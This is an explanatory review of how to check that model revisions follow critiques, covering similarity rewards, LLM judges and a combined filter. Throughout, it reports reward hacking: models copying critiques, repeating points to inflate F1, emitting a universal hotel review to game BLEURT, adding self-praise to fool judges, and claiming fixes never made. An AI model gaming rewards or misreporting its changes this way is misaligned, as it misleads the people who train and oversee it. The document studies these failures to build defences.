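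Some models reuse a critique's wording even without being rewarded for it. D'Arcy and colleagues had GPT-4 write edits to papers in response to review comments, and 48% of its edits did this. One reviewer wanted the method tested on "more natural perturbations, e.g. noisy input, blurring", and GPT-4's edit repeated the phrase almost word for word. Its edits often read like standalone replies to the reviewer instead of parts of the paper. If edits that reused the wording always scored higher than the others, keeping the highest-scoring of five edits for each comment would raise the share that reused it from 48% to 96% in one round.

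These edits had some value. Two experts compared GPT-4's edits with those of the papers' authors and found GPT-4's more thorough in 25% of cases, the authors' more thorough in 29%, and no difference in the rest. GPT-4 could use placeholders for results it didn't have, and the experts knew which edits were GPT-4's. The authors' edits were more technical in 38% of cases and GPT-4's in 12%. Rewarding similarity to the comment would push a model further towards restating the request and away from the details that only the authors can supply.

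### High scores for bad text

Researchers had problems with similarity rewards well before anyone applied them to critiques. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *BLEUBERI* that earlier attempts to train models on BLEU and related scores led to unstable training and worse output. Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) dismiss ROUGE in *Cut the CARP* as too easy to game for evaluating stories.

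Neural metrics can fail in stranger ways. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models on several metrics that compare a translation with a human reference. One was BLEURT, a neural network that had itself learned from human ratings. For each sentence, the model proposed twelve translations, and training reduced

> risk = sum over the translations of probability × error

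where a translation's error is lower when the metric scores it higher.

The English-to-German model's BLEURT scores rose by 15% while its translation quality collapsed. It translated 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, regardless of their meaning, as one of two nearly identical versions of a garbled hotel review praising the location and the staff. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you". BLEU fell to zero and COMET became negative. Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the translation training data, which made the text easy for the model to produce, and BLEURT did not penalise it.

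The failure depended on the language and the metric. Training on BLEURT caused no collapse in the three directions into English. Training on BERTScore caused no collapse when translating from English to German, though it raised BERTScore by less than 1%. BLEU did not improve, which is unsurprising since the researchers had already chosen their starting model by its BLEU score.

A more recent failure involved critiques. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to critique two responses and then say which was better. A model has an even chance of guessing the verdict, so a correct verdict does not show that its critique was sound. The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled one a person had written of the same responses. Another language model extracted the main points of both critiques and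 measured how well they matched, so the human critique served as a reference text.

The researchers first rewarded the model for recall, the share of the human's points that it also made. The model learned to write too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. Recall had looked like a good choice because, when the researchers tested several ways of scoring 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, the most accurate version used recall and was right 94% of the time. But those critiques were written before any model had a reason to exploit recall, so the test could not reveal the problem.

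F1, which penalises extra points, worked for longer, but later in training the model began repeating identical criticisms. Repetition can raise F1 if the scoring model counts a repeated point as another match. Suppose the human made two points, and the model makes one of them plus one unrelated point. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Making the matching point twice would then raise precision to 2/3 and F1 to 0.57. The reward required an F1 above 0.5, so the repetition would turn a failing score into a passing one.

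### Weak training signals

Sometimes a model gains little from a similarity reward, even by cheating. This happened with CARP, a similarity model that Matiana and colleagues trained on 1.38 million pairs of story passages and readers' critiques. CARP has one network for passages and another for critiques, trained together contrastively. To stop the networks from matching pairs by shared words, the researchers masked quotations of four or more words in the critiques and replaced names with generic ones.

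CARP learned to match critiques with the passages they were written about, which makes it a poor measure of whether a revision followed a critique. One critique used to test it was "Could use more visual imagery". Passages with too little imagery presumably match this critique best, so a revision that adds imagery should match it less well. A developer might therefore have to reward low similarity when a critique describes a fault.

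In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem because they used CARP to score stories rather than revisions. They wrote a short description of the kind of story they wanted and rewarded GPT-2, a small language model, when CARP scored its story as similar to the description. In some early attempts the model exploited the reward and its output collapsed, and in others it learned nothing. Many CARP scores were middling, so they did little to distinguish one story from another during training.

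The researchers replaced the free-form comparison with a choice among six labels. To find them, they grouped CARP's critique embeddings into 91 clusters, discarded or merged the unclear ones, and chose six well-separated labels, such as music, fighting and imagery. They then tuned CARP on about 1,000 examples per label. In a study with 25 readers, the readers recognised the intended topic in 61.5% of stories from the model trained with the new version, 53.3% with the original CARP and 48.9% from a much larger model that received the topic in its prompt. The readers judged which topic a story matched, not how good it was, and a badly written story can still be easy to match. One "imagery" story, for example, describes a creature "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness". Six fixed labels also can't express specific requests such as "mention that his sister apologised", which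 are what make critiques useful.

BERTScore gave an even weaker signal when Zhao and colleagues used it alone for preference training. They scored each reconstruction against the original text and trained on 18,295 pairs of higher- and lower-scoring reconstructions.

| Reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
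| Gist score | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |

Training on BERTScore did not raise BERTScore. Training on the gist score improved both gist and detail but lowered BERTScore, so the two kinds of reward favoured different texts. The comparison gives the gist reward an advantage, because the same language model supplied that reward and judged the final results. The finding that training on BERTScore did not raise it does not depend on that judge.

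### Why BLEU worked with good references

Chang and colleagues obtained much better results with BLEU, the oldest and crudest of these scores. They trained models to follow general instructions, such as writing tasks, and rewarded each response for its BLEU score against a reference answer. Each model trained on 5,000 prompts and wrote eight responses to each, which were compared with one another during training. The table shows average results on four benchmarks, where GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers.

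| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the reference answers | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Rewarded at random | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Rewarded by BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Rewarded by a model trained on human preferences | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came close to the reward model for the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it for Llama. Random rewards did far worse, so the gains did not come from the training procedure alone. People found no sign that the BLEU-trained model had learned to write bad text that scores well. Two annotators compared 120 of its answers with answers from the model trained on human preferences, and rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good 67.5% and 52.5% of the time. (They were co-authors of the paper, but they did not know which model had written which answer.)

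After training, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word found in fewer than 1% of the references. Copying the references can't explain this, and Chang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning amplified a tendency the model already had.

BLEU's agreement with people depended on the quality of the reference. In a separate test on chatbot conversations, BLEU agreed with people's choice between two responses more than 72% of the time when the reference came from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With references from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, and always choosing the longer response did better, at 65.1%.

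A good reference protects against gaming partly because it is itself a good answer, so a model that maximizes its BLEU score against the reference produces an acceptable answer. If the model instead maximizes similarity to a critique, it ends up writing the critique.

The reference also has the advantage of being hidden from the model during training. Chang and colleagues gave their model only the instruction, so the most reliable way to match the reference answer was to do the task well. A model that revises a text has to be given the critique, which is also the text it needs to match, so it can match it by copying, without understanding the story or what the critic wanted.

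Hiding the reference from a model doesn't by itself stop the model from exploiting the score. The translation models that learned to write hotel reviews weren't given their references either, but BLEURT gave one text a high score against all of those references. That can't happen with BLEU, because a text has to share words with each reference to score high. Longer training might still expose weaknesses in BLEU. The BLEU experiment made only one pass through 5,000 prompts, and Wang and colleagues noticed repeated criticisms only in the later stages of their training.

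### Defences against gaming

A length penalty meant to discourage pasting would not make an honest revision score highest here. Suppose that a developer subtracts an amount c from the F1 for every word that a revision adds. Pasting the critique adds five words to the summary, and the honest revision, which mentions the apology and loses nothing, adds two. The honest revision beats the pasted one only if c is above 0.049, but the unrevised text beats the honest revision if c is above 0.043. A model could also avoid the penalty by pasting the critique and deleting part of the draft. "He was fired. Mention that his sister apologised" is shorter than the draft and has an F1 of 0.77.

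Penalties for copying are more promising. A developer could borrow the rule that Matiana and colleagues used for CARP and ignore any run of four or more words that the revision shares with the critique. The pasted summary would then score no better than the unrevised one, while "his sister apologised" would still count. But the rule is easy to evade. Adding "own" to paste "Mention that his own sister apologised" breaks up the run and gives an F1 of 0.48, still above both honest revisions. The rule also penalises justified copying. If a critic writes "Say that he resigned from the bank in May", the best revision probably contains most of that sentence.

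Developers use copy penalties in other settings. In the project on playing film characters, Wang and colleagues have a model describe a scene, reason about it and then speak the character's next line. Part of the reward measures how much the description and reasoning help a second model predict the true line. The model could raise this reward by drafting its answer in the reasoning, so the researchers remove sentences that copy the answer and subtract a penalty for copying. The model trained with the full reward averaged 73.1 on three measures of quality, compared with 69.8 for a version trained without reinforcement learning. The full reward also includes BERTScore, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the copy penalty.

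Excluding one kind of bad text from the preferred training examples may not stop a model from producing it. Zhao and colleagues never used a reconstruction as a preferred example if at least half of its four-word sequences were repeats. Over four rounds of training on their combined reward, the share of one model's outputs that were this repetitive still rose from 1.5% to 37%, while the model's gist and detail scores kept improving.

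Another defence is to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Castricato and colleagues subtracted a penalty when GPT-2 drifted from its starting point, but some runs collapsed anyway. Yan and colleagues had more success by mixing the BLEURT reward with ordinary training on human translations:

> loss = w × loss from the metric + (1 − w) × loss from predicting the human translation

With w at 0.4 or 0.6, the collapse disappeared and scores on several other metrics improved. This works in translation because human translations are available. A critique pipeline usually has no ideal revisions to train on, which is why it needed a similarity score.

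Rewards can also combine several metrics, so that a trick works only if it scores well on all of them. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT and BERTScore together, the universal hotel review disappeared. The entropy of the translations, a measure of their variety, was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With both metrics it was 11.55 bits, the same as for the human translations and about the maximum possible for 3,003 sentences. However, the evidence for better quality came from other automatic metrics, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a weakness that all the metrics share. Combining ROUGE with BERTScore would do little against pasting, because pasting would probably raise both scores.

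Adding rewards together also lets a model offset a loss on one with a gain on another. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their work on critiques by giving the similarity reward only when the model's verdict was correct. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 61.6% without a similarity reward, 62.8% when the model could earn it regardless of the verdict, and 63.4% when the verdict had to be correct. (The paper gives the last average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) They also told the scoring model to check for repeated points first.

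The same condition could apply to revisions, with the similarity reward given only if a separate check confirms that the requested change was made and nothing else was damaged. A pasted critique would then get no reward, provided that the check works. But the similarity score would only rank revisions that had already passed, and it would still favour those that copy more of the critique. A developer with a reliable check would do better to reward passing it and leave similarity out.

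## Checks that read both the critique and the change

Most current checks of whether a revision made the requested change use a language model as the judge. The judge receives the draft, the critique and the revision, so it can compare what the critic asked for with what changed. How much to trust its answers depends on the prompt and on how closely they have matched people's answers on similar texts.

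### One question about the whole critique

The yes/no questions that Scheurer and colleagues put to InstructGPT in 2023 are the simplest version. A revision's score comes from the model's probabilities for the two answers:

> score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If p(Yes) is 0.6 and p(No) is 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dividing by the sum removes the probability that the model gives to other words. Unlike a bare answer, the score lets a program rank revisions that would all get "Yes". The method's 56.0% win rate against a random choice came from a model that is now several years old.

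Newer prompts ask the judge to reason before scoring. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. It reads a conversation, the user's complaint about an answer, and a revised answer. It then states what the user wanted, compares the old answer with the new one, checks whether the revision broke anything else, and gives a score from 1 to 5 and a yes or no.

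Two annotators judged some of the same revisions. They had to answer no if the revision did only part of what the user asked, announced a change without making it, or fixed the problem but badly broke something else. On 94 answers in which the researchers had planted an error, the judge and the annotators agreed well (kappa 0.81). On 63 answers from real conversations, kappa was only 0.24. For the planted errors, the judge received feedback that explained the fix. Real users often write only that something is wrong, so both the judge and the annotators have to guess what would count as fixing it. The annotators also said they could not rule out new errors in such long and varied answers.

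### Checking each point separately

Splitting a critique into points and checking each one can identify revisions that do only part of what the critic asked, which a single yes-or-no judgment would miss. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* uses a version of this method on 5,652 review comments. A model first classifies whether the comment raises a valid issue, then whether the programmer addressed none, some or all of its points. The validity check is worth copying because a revision that follows a mistaken critique makes a poor training example.

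*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such check, made at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. There, 18,946 reviewers received suggestions from a language model for making their reviews clearer. When a reviewer then edited the review, Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the original review, the edited review, one of the original comments and the suggestion about that comment, and judged whether the reviewer had adopted the suggestion. It counted 12,222 of 18,322 suggestions as adopted.

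Under the prompt, the judge had to answer no if the original comment still appeared word for word. That rule is too strict for revisions that only add text. In one of the paper's examples of an adopted suggestion, the reviewer kept the original sentence and pasted two suggested questions after it.

To test the judge, the researchers labelled 222 suggestions by hand and found that it was 92% accurate. It missed only 2 of the 132 suggestions that people had labelled as adopted, but wrongly counted 13 of the other 90 as adopted. When the researchers reread these 15 cases, they decided that the human label had been wrong in 10. They may well be right, but rereading only the disagreements can raise the judge's measured accuracy and cannot lower it.

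Judgments of single points are often fairly accurate. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small open model agreed with two of the researchers on 89.3% of 664 items, each asking whether a response met one criterion. But the more points a critique has, the more likely it is that at least one verdict is wrong. At that rate, if errors are independent, all four verdicts on a four-point critique would be correct only 64% of the time.

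A program can also start from the changes instead of the critique. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) has a model read the edits that programmers made after a review and list every issue those edits fixed. Comparing this list with the points of a critique would show which changes nobody requested.

### Counting what broke

Checking only the requested points misses damage elsewhere. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured both for AI agents that search the web and write long research reports. Each research question came with a list of criteria that a good report should meet. A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each criterion as absent, partly covered or fully covered, before and after a revision. From these scores the researchers calculated:

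> incorporation rate = requested criteria fully covered after the revision / all requested criteria
>
> break rate = criteria whose coverage fell / criteria at least partly covered before

The summary that added the sister's apology but dropped the job and the quarrel has an incorporation rate of 1/1. Its break rate is 2/3, because it dropped two of the three things the draft covered (the job, the quarrel and the move home).

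The five agents fully covered the requested content about 92% of the time, but broke an average of 31% of what their reports had covered before. They still broke 21% when the request was only about format, which should have left the content as it was. With only a general instruction to reflect and revise, they broke about 13%, so specific requests seem to do more damage than vague ones. Later revisions also undid earlier ones. By the fourth version, one agent's reports met only 66% of all the requests made so far, although it handled most new requests correctly. When a separate model that follows instructions well made the revisions, the share broken after content requests fell to about 10% for the two agents tested.

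Two of the researchers checked 60 verdicts in which the judge had flagged a criterion as broken, and they agreed with at least 95% of them. This shows that the reported breaks were mostly real, but not how many breaks the judge missed.

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found lower compliance on harder tasks. Their test gives a model up to K attempts at a problem, with feedback after each failure. Of 842 revisions, 22% satisfied none of the feedback, 34% some of it and 44% all of it. Many of the revisions that satisfied all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. This was most common on tasks with long lists of requirements.

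Claude Opus 5.5 produced these labels. It listed each request, judged whether the next attempt satisfied it, and quoted the attempt as evidence. A program confirmed that all 2,029 quotations were genuine, but nobody checked the labels against human labels. Claude Sonnet independently labelled 165 of the revisions and agreed on 80%, with a kappa of 0.73, though two related models may share the same mistakes. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) also gives reason for caution, because rewriting rubrics to be clearer without using human labels made five judges agree more with one another but not with people.

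### Running tests

A revised program can be tested by running it. In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent revise websites in response to critiques. Before training models on the results, they tested a sample of the revised sites. Each site had to compile and pass an automatic scan for coding errors, and another agent tried to complete a task on it, such as a search or a purchase. On sites built by one of the two models used, agents completed 81% of the tasks on the original versions and a higher share on the versions revised with each of four kinds of critique.

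The results of tests like these are hard to dispute, but the tests check only what someone wrote them to check. Li and colleagues note that a site can compile, pass the scan and still show a blank page. Tests can also be wrong. In 15 of the 100 coding tasks that Yen and colleagues started with, the tests called a function that the instructions never named.

A program can also run a few tests on ordinary prose, such as counting words or searching for a phrase that the critic wanted removed. If the phrase is still there, the reviser usually hasn't made the requested change. A missing phrase doesn't prove that the claim is gone, since the reviser may have reworded it.

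Records of what happened to a critique are a weaker substitute for these checks. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem. It cites a company where programmers marked 73.8% of automated review comments as resolved, which does not show that they fixed the problems those comments raised.

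### Revising without the critique

None of these checks shows that the critique caused the change. Control revisions, made without the critique and checked by the same judge, can show this. The effect of the critique is the difference in success rate between revisions made with it and those made without it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this for 2,000 answers with planted errors and 1,000 from real conversations. They also asked a judge which of the two revisions was the better answer, without showing it the user's feedback. The last column covers only the cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

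| Model that revised | Problems | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

Gemini fixed most of the planted errors unprompted. A filter that keeps its successful revisions would therefore collect mostly changes the model would have made anyway.

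The last column shows the risk of asking a judge which text is better when the question is whether the revision followed the critique. For the planted errors, preferring the unfixed answer is a mistake, and the researchers found that the judge favoured stylistic polish. The figures for real conversations are less certain, because the judge that decided which answers were fixed agreed poorly with people there. Judges also did worse on errors they could not find themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash compared Qwen's revisions, it picked the fixed answer 87.7% of the time if it had fixed the same error without feedback, and 72.2% if it had needed the feedback. Including the critique in the judge's prompt should help, since the critique shows the judge where to look.

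A control can expose a useless critique, as in Yen and colleagues' results. On a set of knowledge-heavy tasks, models that tried again without seeing their earlier answer or any feedback met 36.5% of the requirements they had failed the first time. They met 36.8% with critiques from a model that did not know the grading criteria, and 73.8% with critiques from one that did.

The ICLR experiment used people instead of models. Thakkar and colleagues randomly chose which reviews would receive suggestions. Of the reviewers who received them, 26.6% edited their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% figure excludes reviewers who were selected but got no suggestions, mostly because their reviews were already good. At least 22% of all selected reviewers made edits, so the suggestions still had a clear effect. The control does not show how many of the 12,222 adopted suggestions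 reviewers would have thought of themselves. The researchers could have measured this by writing suggestions for the control group, keeping them hidden, and having the judge look for them in the edited reviews.

### Where judges go wrong

Small changes to a prompt's wording can change a judge's verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on ten questions, using two prompts with the same meaning and twenty trials each. The answer that a judge usually preferred changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

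When a judge compares two texts, their order matters too. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Running each comparison in both orders at least identifies the unreliable verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), judges were correct on 60–69% of pairs when their verdict stayed the same after the swap, and on 47–51%, no better than chance, when it changed.

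Some judges are too strict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with experts on 89–98% of the criteria that the experts considered violated, but on only 22–49% of those they considered met. Suppose that 70% of revisions follow their critiques, and that a strict judge passes 35% of these and 5% of the rest. Then 94% of the revisions it passes followed their critiques, but it rejects nearly two thirds of the revisions that did. Other judges err in favour of bigger changes. The judges in the 2025 study of scientific writing did this, but they still agreed with people 82.1% of the time when only one of two revisions had followed the instruction.

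A model may also say that it made a change when it didn't. In one example from Yen and colleagues, the coding model Qwen3 Coder Flash had given a function the wrong name. On its fourth attempt, it described the naming problem correctly but still submitted the function under the old name. Running the code catches this error immediately, but a judge that reads the explanation might miss it. A model's own list of its changes could similarly mislead a judge. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges that received a faulty record alongside the texts missed faults that they had caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record might be incomplete, three of the four judges caught most of those faults again, but their earlier false alarms also returned.

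In training, such claims become a strategy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, writes a judge's score as

> score = true quality + bias + noise

A model trained to raise a judge's score can do so by exploiting the judge's bias. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model in training began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge rewarded them. The researchers trained a better judge, raising its F1 against human labels from 0.515 to 0.728, and added a criterion that penalised such self-praise. The behaviour then stopped in their experiments.

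A better judge does not remove the problem if the list of criteria is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models learned to meet the listed criteria while becoming less accurate, relevant and concise in ways the list did not cover. A stronger judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality. Similarly, training a model only on whether it made the changes a critique requested does not penalize it for damaging the rest of the text.

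Finally, judges cost more than similarity scores. For the method that trains a critic model on 24,000 revisions, checking three points per critique with three votes per point would take 216,000 judgments. Don-Yehiya and colleagues spent about $2,000 to create, revise and judge 3,000 answers with Gemini models. Smaller judges reduce the cost, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheaper, faster models tend to make errors on the same cases as language models. Adding one as a second judge would therefore catch few extra errors.

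### Cheap jobs for similarity

Comparing the revision with the draft detects unchanged text and takes very little computation. This is useful because unchanged revisions can be common. In Yen and colleagues' coding tests, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were exact copies of the previous attempt. Thakkar and colleagues similarly ignored any edit of five characters or fewer, to exclude corrected typos.

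In long documents, word overlap can narrow down which edits a judge needs to read, as BM25 did for the review comments in *ARIES*. A program can also flag revisions that share a long run of words with the critique, but it should only flag them, because copying is sometimes right. For example, the ICLR reviewer who pasted in two suggested questions did what the suggestion proposed.

If a human-written reference exists, similarity to that reference, but not to the critique, can break ties between revisions that have passed every other check.

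### A combined filter

These pieces fit together into a filter that does the cheap steps first:

1. Check the critique against the source. If it asks for something false, discard it.
2. Split the critique into points and label each as an addition, a deletion, a correction or a change of form. Also list what the draft says that the critic did not ask to change.
3. Discard revisions that are identical to the draft, and flag those that copy a long run of words from the critique.
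4. Run whatever tests the points allow, such as word counts, searches for deleted phrases or the code itself.
5. For each remaining point, give a judge the draft and the revision with the changes marked, but not the reviser's own account of them. Ask for a verdict and a quotation, and have a program confirm that the quotation is real. For a deletion, the judge quotes the passage of the draft that has gone.
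6. Ask the judge whether each item on the list of things to keep is still there.
7. Keep revisions that pass every point and break nothing. If several pass, choose one at random or compare them in both orders.

The filter still doesn't show whether the critique caused the change. If that matters, a developer can have the model revise a few hundred of the drafts without their critiques and pass those revisions through the same steps.

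Repeated votes help find doubtful cases. In *Edit Recommendation*, a judge voted three times on whether a predicted request would satisfy every requirement of a user's real one. It agreed with a human annotator on 95% of the cases where its votes were unanimous, but on only two of the four where they were split. Four cases are too few to prove much, but having a person check split votes is a sensible precaution.

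### Testing the filter on a small sample

A random sample would contain few of the critiques that matter most. If 8% of critiques ask for a deletion, 100 random examples include about eight. A better sample has equal numbers of each type, for example 40 revisions each for additions, deletions, corrections, changes of form and vague remarks. How well LLM judges agree with people is likely to differ by type. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges' agreement with people reached 88% of the level of people's agreement with each other on a verifiable criterion, but only 58% and 66% on two subjective ones.

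Half of each group should be revisions the filter accepted and half revisions it rejected, with the verdicts hidden from the annotators. At the speed annotators compared summaries in 2023, one person would need about three and a half hours to label all 200. At least two people should label the full set, since a filter can't be expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other. With three annotators, a developer can also leave each one out in turn and check whether the filter or the omitted annotator agrees better with the other two. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) uses this method to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator.

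The results then need weighting, because half of the sample was deliberately drawn from revisions the filter rejected. Suppose the filter accepts 70% of revisions for deletion critiques, and people approve 18 of the 20 accepted examples and 4 of the 20 rejected ones. Out of 1,000 revisions, the filter accepts 700, of which about 630 are good, and rejects 300, of which about 60 are good. So about 90% of the revisions it accepts are good, and it rejects about 9% of all the good ones. The 90% is based on only 20 examples, so its margin of error is about 13 points. A sample of that size is enough to discover that a filter fails on deletions, but too small to choose between two decent filters.

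Planted failures, such as a pasted critique or a change that the model announces but doesn't make, are easy to add to the sample. They can't replace real examples, as the drop in kappa from 0.81 to 0.24 in the user-feedback study shows. The sample also goes out of date once a model trains on the filter's outputs, so a developer needs to label new revisions after each round of training, including some with the highest scores.
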